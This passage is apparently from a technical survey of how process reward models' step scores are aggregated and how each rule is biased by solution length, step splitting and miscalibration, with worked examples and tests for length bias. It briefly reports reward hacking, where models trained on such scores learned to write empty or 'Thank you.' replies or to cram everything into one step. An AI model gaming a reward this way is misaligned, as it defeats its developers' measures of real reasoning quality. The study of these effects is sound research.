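$$0.999^{30} \approx 0.970,$$

but the PRM's scores give

$$0.97^{30} \approx 0.401.$$

This can reverse a ranking. Compare that 30-step solution with an 8-step one that has seven equally safe steps and one doubtful step with a 0.60 probability of being correct. The true probability that all steps are correct is 0.970 for the long solution and 0.596 for the short one. If the PRM scores the doubtful step accurately but gives every safe step 0.97, the products become 0.401 and 0.485. The short solution then ranks higher despite being less likely to be correct, because of an error of less than three percentage points on each safe step.

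Miscalibration leaves the ranking of solutions unchanged if the PRM turns each true probability $p$ into $p^k$ with the same $k$ for all steps, because this multiplies every logarithm by $k$. Turning 0.999 into 0.97 takes a $k$ of about 30. The same $k$ would turn 0.60 into roughly 0.0000002, so a doubtful step would still lower the product far more than a safe one. Miscalibration harms the ranking when it multiplies the logarithms of safe steps by a larger factor than those of bad steps.

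*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a monotonic transformation of the true probability of success preserves the ranking but changes the calibration. This is true when each candidate has a single score, but transforming step scores and then multiplying them can change the ranking of solutions.

Most published evidence suggests that PRM scores are too high. Lightman and colleagues' PRM and the models in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* are biased toward calling steps correct, and *Know What You Don't Know* found that leading PRMs often overestimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed. Inflated scores make the product penalize length too little. The product of real PRM scores can therefore be too harsh or too lenient on long solutions, and the formula alone doesn't determine which.

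A PRM's scores can be too high on average but too low for steps that are almost certainly right. This can happen when the PRM compresses its scores into a narrow range, for example by giving 0.60 to steps that are almost certainly wrong and 0.97 to steps that are almost certainly right. Multiplying by 0.60 lowers a flawed solution's score too little, while multiplying by 0.97 at many steps lowers a long correct solution's score too much. Both errors favor short flawed solutions over long correct ones.

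Noisy labels could produce such a ceiling. A PRM learns how often steps of a given kind are labeled positive, which differs slightly from how often they are correct. If labelers wrongly reject 3% of correct steps, a PRM that fits the labels exactly will score correct steps 0.97. Even careful human labels are likely to contain some such noise. Lightman and colleagues screened their labelers with 30 test questions and admitted those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time.

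Developers can reduce the average error with a small number of labeled examples. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each step is correct and measures its expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. On ProcessBench, adjusting the scores with 100 labeled examples cut this gap from 0.073 to 0.011. The remaining error could still matter when many scores are multiplied. If every step of a 30-step solution were correct with probability 0.999 and the model scored each one 0.011 too low, the product would be 0.70 instead of 0.97. This example is pessimistic because the average gap includes errors in both directions and on steps of every quality.

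Errors in step scores change the product more when they all go in the same direction. Independent random errors of about one percentage point partly cancel, and over 30 steps they typically move the product by 5% or 6%. If every score is one percentage point too low, the product falls by about 26%. When a PRM's errors are consistent, scores near 1 must be accurate to about a third of a percentage point to keep a 30-step product within 10% of the true value, and to about a tenth of a point for 100 steps.

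A score between 0 and 1 can also be far from the true probability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested a reward model trained on 26 million pairs of preferred and rejected responses. After its scores were rescaled to between 0 and 1, a predicted 0.90 corresponded to a true rate of 0.47. A developer who adapts such a model to score steps has no reason to treat the product of the scores as the probability that every step is correct.

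### The same text cut into more steps

If a segmentation rule cuts a solution into 10 steps and each scores 0.97, the product is 0.737. If another rule cuts the same text into 20 steps and each also scores 0.97, the product is 0.544, about a quarter lower.

A calibrated PRM would not behave this way. If someone splits a step into two parts, $a$ and $b$, the probability that the whole step is correct is

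$$P(a \text{ and } b) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a).$$

The scores of the two parts should therefore multiply to the score of the original step. If the original scored 0.97 and its halves are equally risky, each half should score $\sqrt{0.97} \approx 0.985$, and 20 such halves multiply to 0.737 again. If a PRM gives every half 0.97 instead, the product falls to about 0.544. With calibrated scores, the product doesn't depend on how the solution is divided into steps, at least when each part still has a clear meaning.

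*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) observes that the field has no principled way to decide where one thought ends and the next begins, and that PRMs sometimes penalize valid partial steps because they were cut at an awkward point in the syntax. These penalties can make finer cutting lower the product even more. If ten of the 20 half-steps scored 0.90 because they broke off in the middle of an equation, and the other ten scored 0.97, the product would fall to 0.257.

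Splitting a solution into too few steps distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) notes that splitting at blank lines can fail when a solution has none or lacks clear structure, as with code, and instead prompts a language model to insert a marker between steps. Without such a fix, a solution with no blank lines counts as one step, so its score isn't multiplied by any others. If the PRM gives that step 0.80, the solution beats one with 10 steps scored 0.97 each, whose product is 0.737. It wins because of its layout, even though the PRM scored every step of the other solution higher.

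This matters when the candidates in a pool come from different models or prompts, since one model may put every equation on its own line while another writes dense paragraphs. It also matters when a developer changes the model that writes the solutions but keeps the PRM and the rule for combining step scores.

### When the writer can repair an error

Even a perfectly calibrated product of step scores gives only the probability that every step is correct. When later steps can repair earlier errors, the probability of a correct final answer may be much higher, and the gap can widen as solutions get longer.

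A simple model makes the difference visible. Let each step have a 3% chance of introducing an error, let the writer later repair four errors out of five, and let any unrepaired error spoil the answer. Each step then has a lasting risk of only 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, and the chance of a right answer after $T$ steps is $0.994^T$:

| Number of steps | Chance that every step is correct | Chance of a right answer |
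|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.784 | 0.953 |
| 25 | 0.467 | 0.860 |

The longer solution is still riskier, but by much less than the product implies. The gap between the two solutions' chances is 0.317 in the first column and 0.093 in the second. Multiplying step scores would therefore favor short attempts over long ones too often, even if the step scores were accurate.

Correcting an error also makes a solution longer. A correcting step that scores 0.97 reduces the product by another 3%, even though it fixes the answer. The low score of the original error usually reduces the product far more. For example, an incorrect step that scores 0.20 reduces it by 80%.

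The results in *ToolComp* suggest the same is true of agents. Nath and colleagues generated 50 attempts at each task and repeatedly drew 30 of them, keeping the one with the highest score. That attempt was right 23.06% of the time when its score was the product of its step scores, and 60.25% when it was the maximum. The arithmetic mean doesn't shrink when an attempt gains steps with the same score, yet it reached only 25.74%, and the minimum reached 23.68%, so the product's bias toward short attempts is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 37 points. Nath and colleagues attribute the poor results of the minimum and the mean to errors that the agents later repaired. Such errors probably explain most of the product's poor result too, with its bias toward short attempts making it somewhat worse.

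### The same problem in machine translation

Zheng credits earlier work on translation with the observation that the product is sensitive to length. A neural translation model writes one word at a time, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Systems usually look for a likely translation with beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps only the best few at each step. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) explained that this search favors short translations because each added word adds a negative log probability to the total. Its first remedy was to divide that total by the length, just as the geometric mean divides the sum of the log step scores by the number of steps.

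Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, showed how bad the effect can become. They translated from Russian to English and varied the beam size, the number of partial translations kept at each step. Quality is measured here in BLEU, which rewards overlap with a reference translation:

| Beam size | Length relative to the reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
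| 10 | 0.90 | 24.9 |
| 150 | 0.81 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 3.7 |

With the widest beam, 37.3% of the translations were empty. An empty translation needs only one decision, to stop at once, so its score includes only one low probability. In one example, the correct translation already scored lower than the empty one by the third step. A narrow search avoids this error only because it discards the empty translation early, when many partial translations still score higher. A wide search keeps it until the longer candidates score lower.

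Best-of-N could run into a similar problem as the candidate pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to include a very short wrong solution with fairly good scores. Two steps at 0.70 multiply to 0.49, which beats the correct 25-step solution at 0.467. Lightman and colleagues used the product but didn't see such a collapse. Their PRM's lead over majority voting widened as the number of samples grew to 1,860. With a strong enough PRM, the benefit of more correct candidates can outweigh the risk from short wrong ones.

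Murray and Chiang attribute the preference for short translations essentially to the model rather than the search. Part of their explanation doesn't apply to PRMs. In their account, the fault arises because a translation model must divide a total probability of 1 among all possible continuations, so once it has overrated the beginning of a sentence, it can't correct the mistake later. This division also makes good translations improbable, because every acceptable synonym takes probability from the others. A PRM scores each step without dividing a total among alternatives, so it can give a sound step 0.999 however many other sound steps were possible, and a wrong step 0.01 even if everything before it scored well.

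## How the minimum, the last step, averages and sums respond to length

Replacing the product with another rule changes how length affects the solution score but rarely removes the effect. The minimum also favors short solutions, though usually less than the product does. Averages can hide an error in a long solution, and sums give higher scores to solutions with more steps.

### The minimum

An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it if the other scores stay the same. A longer solution has more chances to contain a low score, even if all its steps are correct. Order statistics, the part of probability theory that deals with the smallest and largest values in a sample, gives the size of the effect.

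Suppose a PRM scores correct steps uniformly between 0.8 and 1, each independently of the others. The chance that all $T$ scores exceed a value $x$ in that range is $((1-x)/0.2)^T$, so the expected minimum is

$$E[\min] = 0.8 + \int_{0.8}^{1}\left(\frac{1-x}{0.2}\right)^{T}dx = 0.8 + \frac{0.2}{T+1}.$$

The expected minimum is 0.84 for 4 steps and 0.81 for 19. The expected product of the same scores is $0.9^T$, which falls from 0.656 to 0.135. The minimum levels off because no correct step can score below 0.8, so ranking by the minimum places a correct solution of any length above every solution that has a wrong step scored below 0.8.

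Real PRMs give some correct steps much lower scores, and the minimum then keeps falling. Suppose instead that a correct step scores below $x$ with probability $x^9$, for any $x$ between 0 and 1. The average score is still 0.9, but 13% of correct steps score below 0.8 and 1% score below 0.6. The expected minimum is now

$$E[\min] = \prod_{k=1}^{T}\frac{9k}{9k+1} = \frac{9}{10}\times\frac{18}{19}\times\frac{27}{28}\times\cdots,$$

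which has no floor above zero:

| Number of correct steps | Scores uniform from 0.8 to 1 | Same average, longer lower tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 49 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 99 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

With the longer tail, 4% of correct 4-step solutions contain a step scored below 0.6, compared with 39% of correct 49-step solutions. The minimum would rank all of these solutions below a short flawed solution whose worst step scored 0.6. The length penalty under the minimum therefore depends on the lowest few percent of the scores a PRM gives to correct steps, and the average score is a poor predictor of it.

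Even when the minimum levels off, it can still strongly favor the shorter of two correct solutions, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Suppose one solution has 4 steps, the other has 19, and all 23 step scores come independently from the same continuous distribution. Each score is equally likely to be the lowest, so the lowest falls in the longer solution with probability 19/23, or 83%. The shorter solution therefore ranks higher 83% of the time, whether the distribution's lower tail is short or long. This doesn't reduce accuracy, since both solutions are correct, but it affects which solution a reader sees or is used in later training.

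The scores within one solution are probably not fully independent. If they rise and fall together, for example because the PRM gives middling scores to every step of a hard problem, an extra step is less likely to set a new low, so the length penalty shrinks. If all steps get the same score, the number of steps has no effect on the minimum.

The minimum also depends on where the segmentation rule cuts the text. Suppose the weakest step of a solution has a 0.64 chance of being correct, and a different rule divides it into two equally risky parts. A calibrated PRM would score each part 0.8, which leaves the product unchanged but raises the minimum from 0.64 to 0.8 if every other step scores at least 0.8. Finer cutting can therefore spread a risk over several steps so that none of them scores low. If the PRM instead scores both parts 0.64, the minimum doesn't change.

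The minimum has been attractive for training because length affects it less. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in a blog post on training a language model with PRM scores, chose it over the product partly because the product approaches 0 when a solution has many steps. The model still learned to write almost nothing. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the same method, reports that training on PRM scores alone worked well until about the 270th training step. After that, the PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the model gave replies such as "Thank you." or left the reply empty. The paper attributes this to the PRM, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows it. A reply such as "Thank you." contains no mistake, and because it is a single step, it has only one score that could be low.

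### The last step

The last-step rule uses only the final step's score, so the number of steps does not enter the calculation. A 5-step solution and a 50-step solution whose final steps both score 0.9 get the same solution score. Deleting an earlier step changes the solution score only if the PRM scores the final step differently after reading the shortened text.

Zheng measured how often such deletions change which solution is selected. He removed a necessary step from one candidate, had the PRM score the shortened copy afresh and put it in the pool of 32 in place of another candidate. Averaged over seven scoring models and two mathematics benchmarks, the selected solution changed more often under the product than under the minimum, by 10.1 percentage points, or the last step, by 12.7 points. Some changes could have occurred simply because the copy took the previous winner's place in the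 pool. Without those cases, the differences were 9.0 and 12.3 points. The minimum and the last step are thus less sensitive than the product to the loss of a step, although an unchanged selection isn't necessarily correct.

The last-step rule can still respond to length indirectly, through the PRM's score for the final step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that a PRM built on an ordinary language model scores each step without access to later ones, so it cannot detect whether the solution really ends at the last step it scores. If a token limit cuts off a long solution at step 40, the last complete step may be sound and score 0.9, even though the solution contains no answer. Long solutions reach token limits more often, so the last-step rule can wrongly favor them unless the pipeline discards unfinished candidates.

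The final score may also reflect the answer alone. Across the 11 PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the share of solutions with their lowest score on the final step ranged from 9.1% to 54.6%, and it was above 40% for four of them. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, it would fall on the last step 10% of the time in ten-step solutions and 20% of the time in five-step solutions, so shares above 40% are well above the expected rate for all but the shortest solutions.

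With PRMs like these, the minimum penalizes length less, because the lowest score often comes from the answer whether 5 or 25 steps precede it. How often this happens doesn't depend only on the training labels. The answer had the lowest score 44.5% of the time with Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, but only 9.8% of the time with the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained from a Qwen model on the public Math-Shepherd labels.

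Judging a solution only by its answer is most misleading when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found flawed steps in 5.1% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 43.4% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a flawed step, the PRM trained on human labels detected the flaw in 38.2% of cases, the one trained on their own Monte Carlo labels in 22.2%, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd in 3.8%. If a PRM misses most errors that leave the answer intact, a high final score is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

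The last step may also score well because its score no longer reflects an early error. An error in step 3 is followed by 27 steps in a 30-step solution but only two in a 5-step solution, and all of these later steps may follow correctly from the wrong result. PRM800K contains few such steps, and Zhang and colleagues also removed the steps after the first labeled error from their Monte Carlo data, so PRMs trained on either may score the last step unreliably. This is a reason to expect the last-step rule to miss more early errors as solutions grow, though no experiment described here isolates the effect of the distance between the error and the last step.

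### The arithmetic mean

The mean doesn't penalize a correct solution for having more steps. If all the steps score about 0.95, so does the solution, whether it has 5 steps or 50. Its weakness appears when a solution contains an error, because each additional step reduces the weight of the bad one. With one step at 0.1 and the others at 0.95, the mean is

$$\frac{0.95(T-1)+0.1}{T} = 0.95-\frac{0.85}{T}.$$

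The other rules respond quite differently to the same solution:

| Steps, one of them at 0.1 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.780 | 0.606 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| 20 | 0.908 | 0.849 | 0.1 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.933 | 0.908 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a correct 10-step solution whose steps all score 0.92 scores higher than the 20-step flawed solution but lower than the 50-step one. The crossover comes at 29 steps. The geometric mean gives more weight to the low score, but it also dilutes the error as the solution gets longer.

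Dilution also makes the mean less reliable for comparing solutions of equal length. Suppose correct steps vary independently around 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error produces a single step at 0.6. In a 5-step solution, the error lowers the mean by 0.07, while chance variation moves it by about 0.022. In a 50-step solution, the error lowers the mean by only 0.007, about as much as chance variation moves it. The variation shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, but the effect of one error shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. The mean therefore separates correct from flawed solutions less well as they get longer, even when it favors neither short nor long solutions.

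A solution can also raise its mean with harmless padding. If $T$ steps have a mean of $m$ and the writer adds a step scored $s$, the new mean is

$$m' = m + \frac{s-m}{T+1}.$$

The mean rises whenever a new step scores above the current average, whether or not the step contributes anything. The flawed 5-step solution has a mean of 0.78. Adding ten restatements of known facts, each scored 0.99, raises the mean to 0.92 although the error is still there. Zheng's algebra shows that deleting a step raises the geometric mean only if the step scored below that mean, so adding a step that scores above it also raises it.

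In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that averaging step scores narrowed the differences between models. They gave 150 mathematics problems to 14 language models, had a PRM label each step right or wrong, and multiplied the share of right steps by ten. The best model scored 8.50 and the worst 6.58, about 23% lower. The gap was about 52% under a stricter score that deducts points for early errors and for departing from a reference number of steps. They attribute the narrower gap under averaging to the credit a flawed solution still earns for each step that is valid on its own.

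The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the stricter score used a different judge as well as the deductions. Applying the same deductions to the PRM's average is a closer test, and it raised the correlation with human scores from 0.604 to 0.633. Part of this gain is to be expected, because the human graders had instructions to deduct points for early errors and repetition.

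Giving more weight to early steps doesn't solve the problem. *GeoLaux* (2025), a benchmark of long geometry problems, initially weighted step $i$ of $n$ by $e^{-i/n}$, on the grounds that early errors reveal a weaker model. The resulting scores always fell between 0.6 and 1 and did not show the differences between models, since every solution contained some correct steps. In a 20-step solution, this weighting gives the first step 7.7% of the total, compared with 5% in a plain average, so one error there still lowers the score only slightly.

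All of this assumes that the PRM scores the steps after an error normally. If it instead gives low scores to steps that depend on the error, the mean can work well. In a 20-step solution with an error in step 3, scores of 0.95 for the first two steps and 0.1 for the rest give a mean of 0.185. This may be one reason the mean often does about as well as the minimum in accuracy tests. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports slightly better results with the mean but keeps the minimum as its default because one error invalidates a proof.

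Cheng and colleagues use a weighted average that lies between the mean and the minimum. It gives lower scores more weight:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-p_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{-p_j/\tau}}.$$

When $\tau$ is close to zero, the rule gives the minimum, and when $\tau$ is very large, it gives the ordinary mean. Cheng and colleagues used $\tau = 0.1$ in training. At that value, a 50-step solution with one step at 0.1 and the others at 0.95 scores 0.108, compared with 0.933 under the mean. If the bad step scores 0.6 instead, the solution scores 0.638 with 5 steps and 0.809 with 50. The rule largely keeps extra steps from diluting glaring errors, but milder errors still lower the score less as the solution grows.

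### Sums, log-odds and the maximum

Adding the step scores favors longer solutions, because each step contributes a positive number. Twenty steps scored 0.5 each add up to 10, which is more than the 9 from nine steps with perfect scores of 1.

An extra step can raise a sum of log-odds while lowering a sum of log-probabilities. For example, a step scored 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so it contributes $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ to the sum of log-odds. The same step contributes $\log 0.9 \approx -0.105$ to the sum of log-probabilities.

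Summing log-odds makes sense when several independent witnesses testify about one fact, because each credible witness makes the fact more likely. Each step in a derivation, however, makes a new claim that could be wrong. A step scored 0.1 subtracts 2.2 from the sum, and one additional step at 0.9 cancels it. A restatement scored 0.99 adds 4.6, enough to cancel two such errors. A flawed 20-step solution with one step at 0.1 and 19 at 0.9 scores 39.6, while a correct 10-step solution with every step at 0.97 scores 34.8.

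When a step scores below 0.5, its log-odds are negative, so each extra step like it lowers the total instead of raising it. PRMs trained on soft Monte Carlo labels may give such scores to sound steps in problems that the sampling model rarely solves. Summing log-odds can then favor long solutions to easy problems and short solutions to hard ones.

Results from *MM-PRM* (2025), a PRM of this kind for mathematics problems with images, fit that account. Its developers sampled 16 solutions per problem from several models and compared six rules with a random choice. With solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, the results on two benchmarks were as follows:

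| Rule | OlympiadBench | MathVision |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Sum of log-odds | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Arithmetic mean | 15.3% | 18.4% |
| Mean of odds | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Maximum | 16.7% | 20.6% |

The three rules that did worse than chance all penalize extra steps when the scores are below 0.5, while the three that did well don't. The first three may have favored short, failed attempts, which would explain the split, but the accuracies alone can't confirm this. On both benchmarks, every rule beat random choice when the solutions came from MM-Policy, a version of the same model that the developers had trained to write clearly marked steps. This may be because its solutions varied less in their number of steps.

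The mean of odds does not directly reward extra steps, but padding can easily raise it. Adding one restatement scored 0.99 to ten steps scored 0.9 each raises the mean odds from 9 to 17.2.

The maximum tends to rise with the number of steps, whereas the minimum tends to fall. If correct steps are scored uniformly between 0.8 and 1, the expected maximum over $T$ steps is $1 - 0.2/(T+1)$, which is 0.96 for 4 steps and 0.99 for 19. The 19-step solution wins 83% of comparisons with the 4-step one, the same share it loses under the minimum. A long flawed solution also has more chances to contain a high-scoring step, and one is enough to give it a high maximum. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* reports poor accuracy for this rule, in contrast to the results from *MM-PRM*.

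Reinforcement learning usually defines the value of a step as the expected sum of the rewards from that step on, often with later rewards discounted. Cheng and colleagues replace this sum with the minimum of the remaining step scores, so the value stays within the range of a single score regardless of the number of steps.

### Each rule under four edits

During training, a model can learn to change its solutions in ways that raise its score without improving its reasoning. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the training method penalized responses with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single very long step. So it helps to know how each rule responds to particular changes in a solution's length.

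The table below starts from a solution whose correct steps score around 0.95. The added good step scores 0.99. When a step splits in two, both halves keep its score. Lengthening a solution adds correct steps whose scores vary like those of the existing correct steps. The single error scores 0.1 and comes before the final step. The final step stays in place, and no other score changes. A real PRM may rescore the surrounding steps after any of these edits, which can strengthen or reverse the effect.

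| Rule | Add a good step | Split a step | Lengthen a solution with one error | Lengthen a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, or sum of log-probabilities | Falls slightly | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Minimum | No change | No change | No change unless a new step scores below 0.1 | Falls, by less with each step |
| Last step | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Arithmetic mean | Rises | Moves toward the score of the split step | Rises as the error loses weight | No change on average |
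| Geometric mean | Rises | Moves toward the score of the split step | Rises as the error loses weight | Almost no change on average |
| Sum of scores | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Sum of log-odds | Rises | Rises if the step scores above 0.5 | Rises | Rises |
| Mean of odds | Rises | Moves toward the odds of the split step | Rises as the error loses weight | No change on average |
| Maximum | Rises if the new step scores highest | No change | Rises, by less with each step | Rises, by less with each step |

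## Testing a scoring pipeline for length bias

A developer can test for length bias by analyzing scores the pipeline has already produced, or by editing solutions and scoring them again. Analyzing existing scores takes less work and shows whether length and score are related in ordinary use, but editing can show whether length itself changes the score.

Both tests need a record of each candidate's problem, text, number of steps and step scores, and of whether its final answer is right. Storing the step scores, and not only the solution score, lets a developer recompute the results under every aggregation rule without running the PRM again. Any difference between two rules' results then comes from the rules alone.

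### Comparing candidates within one pool

The basic test uses pairs of correct solutions to the same problem that have different numbers of steps. The developer counts how often the shorter solution scores higher, with a tie counting as half. If the number of steps has no effect, this share should be about 50%. Calculating the share for each problem and then averaging over problems prevents easy problems, which have more correct candidates, from dominating the result.

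*A Long Way to Go* (2023) ran a similar test on general reward models, which score whole responses to all kinds of prompts. It measured the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight responses to the same input, then averaged the correlations. With mathematics problems, the developer can make the test stricter by leaving out the wrong solutions.

The invented pool below shows what to count. Each sound step scores 0.97, and each wrong solution has one step scored 0.60.

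| Candidate | Steps | Final answer | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Right | 0.859 | 0.970 |
| B | 8 | Right | 0.784 | 0.970 |
| C | 12 | Right | 0.694 | 0.970 |
| D | 20 | Right | 0.544 | 0.970 |
| E | 4 | Wrong | 0.548 | 0.860 |
| F | 15 | Wrong | 0.392 | 0.939 |

The four correct solutions form six pairs. The product gives the shorter solution a higher score in all six, while the geometric mean gives both solutions in each pair the same score.

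The developer should also compare the length of the selected solution with the pool average. The product selects A, which has 5 steps, from a pool that averages 10.7. However, a good scorer may also select shorter solutions than average if wrong attempts tend to be long. When the selected solution is correct, comparing it with the other correct candidates is therefore fairer. The correct candidates in this pool average 11.3 steps, so the product still selects an unusually short one.

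Such comparisons need a baseline. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on a synthetic training dataset, examined a general reward model's choices among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest response won 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor, but the model did favor long responses to some extent. The longer responses may also have been better, so these figures can't show whether the preference was a bias.

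A length penalty is most harmful when it ranks a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Any imperfect PRM sometimes ranks a wrong solution above a correct one, so the number of such cases is weak evidence of a length penalty by itself. The developer should compare how often a wrong solution wins when it is shorter than the correct one with how often it wins when it is longer. In the example, the wrong solution is shorter in five pairs and wins one of them, E against D. It is longer in three pairs and wins none. A large gap between these two rates over many problems suggests a length penalty, although errors in short solutions could also be harder to detect. If the gap shrinks when the developer applies another rule to the same step scores, the first rule caused at least part of it.

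Many pairs from a few problems provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs. A pool of 32 correct solutions to one problem contains 496 pairs, but they all draw on the same 32 candidates. A confidence interval should therefore come from resampling whole problems. In one part of StrictPRMBench, an earlier analysis had treated pairs as independent although the same questions appeared in several of them. Zheng corrected this by resampling by question, which made the intervals 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide.

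### Why pooling across problems misleads

The correlation between score and step count is an unreliable test for length bias when it pools solutions to different problems. As shown earlier, differences in problem difficulty can make scores fall as step count rises, even without length bias. They can also hide a bias that affects every problem.

Pooling solutions to different problems can hide length bias. For example, one problem might have two correct solutions with 5 and 10 steps that score 0.80 and 0.70, and another might have two with 15 and 20 steps that score 0.85 and 0.75. The longer solution to each problem scores 0.10 lower, but the correlation between length and score across all four solutions is zero. The second problem has longer solutions and slightly higher scores, which cancels the downward slope within each problem. Best-of-N compares only solutions to the same problem, so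 only the slope within each problem affects which solution it selects.

Pooling responses across prompts has made at least one length correction look more successful than it was. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied a published correction to five general reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were larger in size than before. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five correlations were positive after the correction, and for the same four models they were larger than before. Best-of-N accuracy on those problems also fell by 3.6 points for one model. These models score whole responses, so the numbers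 don't carry over to PRMs, but the same statistical problem applies.

### Editing solutions and scoring them again

Even for the same problem, long and short solutions differ in more than length. They may use different methods, and a PRM may be right to have more confidence in one of them. A developer can avoid most of these other differences by making one change to a solution, having the PRM score the new version, and comparing the two sets of step scores.

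| Edit | Main change in length | What should happen to the solution score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a restatement | One step fewer | Almost no change |
| Delete a step the argument needs | One step fewer | Fall |
| Split a step in two | One step more, with less text in each part | Almost no change |
| Add a true but redundant step | One step more | Almost no change |
| Reword a step at greater length | More text in the same number of steps | Almost no change |

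The right-hand column applies if the score is meant to measure the quality of the reasoning. If the pipeline only needs to predict whether the final answer is correct, deleting a needed step may not matter, because the answer can still be correct without it.

Zheng lists four checks for a deletion. The deletion must change only the intended passage and leave the final answer the same. Someone must judge whether it leaves a gap in the argument. The PRM must also receive both versions in the same format, split into steps by the same rule. This last check is easy to miss. If the pipeline splits at blank lines, for example, a careless deletion could join two neighboring steps and reduce the step count by two.

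Rewording some steps without changing their length is also a useful check. If this changes the scores as much as a longer rewording does, the PRM is probably responding to the wording rather than the length.

### What deletion does before rescoring

Arithmetic gives the effect of deleting step $k$ if all the other step scores stay the same. For the product, the change in the logarithm is

$$\Delta \log P = -\log p_k,$$

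which is positive whenever $p_k$ is below 1. The product therefore rises even if the argument needs the deleted step. For the geometric mean $G$ of a solution with $T$ steps, the change is

$$\Delta \log G = \frac{\log G - \log p_k}{T-1},$$

which is positive only if the deleted step scored below the original geometric mean. The same approach works for the other rules. The table applies it to the solution scored (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9), first without its 0.7 step and then without its opening 0.9 step.

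| Rule | Score rises if the deleted step | All four steps | Without the 0.7 | Without the first 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Scored below 1 | 0.454 | 0.648 | 0.504 |
| Geometric mean | Scored below the geometric mean | 0.821 | 0.865 | 0.796 |
| Arithmetic mean | Scored below the mean | 0.825 | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| Minimum | Was the only step with the lowest score | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Last step | Never, unless it was the final step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
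| Maximum | Never | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum of scores | Never | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Sum of log-odds | Scored below 0.5 | 6.63 | 5.78 | 4.43 |
| Mean of odds | Had odds below the mean | 6.08 | 7.33 | 5.11 |

Deleting the 0.7 step raises the product by 43% but the geometric mean by only 5%. Deleting the first 0.9 step raises the product by 11% and lowers both means. Dividing by the number of steps doesn't make a rule immune to deletion, because a writer can still raise either mean by leaving out the steps that the PRM scores lowest, even if the argument needs them.

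### Why rescoring can cancel the gain

When a needed step disappears, a later step may seem unjustified and score lower. If $p'_t$ is the new score of a remaining step, the full change in the log product is

$$\Delta \log P = -\log p_k + \sum_{t \ne k}\left(\log p'_t - \log p_t\right).$$

The first term is the gain from multiplying one fewer factor, and the sum is the PRM's response to the shortened text. In the example, deleting the 0.7 step raises the product to 0.648 if the other scores stay the same. If the final step's score also drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, below the original 0.454. The two effects would cancel if the final step scored 0.63.

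The product of the remaining scores must therefore fall to $p_k$ times its original value to cancel the gain. This is a 3% fall if the deleted step scored 0.97 and a 50% fall if it scored 0.5. Deletion is most likely to raise the solution's score when the PRM gave a low score to a necessary step, for example because the step was correct but difficult.

On each of two benchmarks, Zheng compared how PRMs respond to 200 deletions of necessary steps and 200 deletions of inert ones, such as restatements. If the remaining steps kept their original scores, nearly every deletion would raise the product. After rescoring, necessary deletions raised it less often than inert ones for every scorer on both benchmarks, by 9 to 41 percentage points. The scorers therefore gave lower scores to some of the solutions with gaps. However, the necessary and inert deletions nearly always came from different questions,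 so other differences between the questions may have affected the comparison.

### StrictPRMBench

A higher score changes the result of best-of-N only if the edited solution beats the other candidates. StrictPRMBench tests this with pools of 32 solutions each, written by the language model QwQ-32B-Preview for problems from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). Five PRMs and two general reward models from the InternLM2 family score the steps. Zheng adapted the general models by having them score the solution up to each step.

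The test copies a highly ranked candidate, removes a necessary step from the copy, rescores it, and puts it in the pool in place of another candidate, normally the last in the list. The full version stays in the pool. A flip occurs when an aggregation rule selects a different candidate from the changed pool than from the original pool. The product and the geometric mean receive the same step scores, so any difference in their flips comes from whether the rule adjusts for the number of steps.

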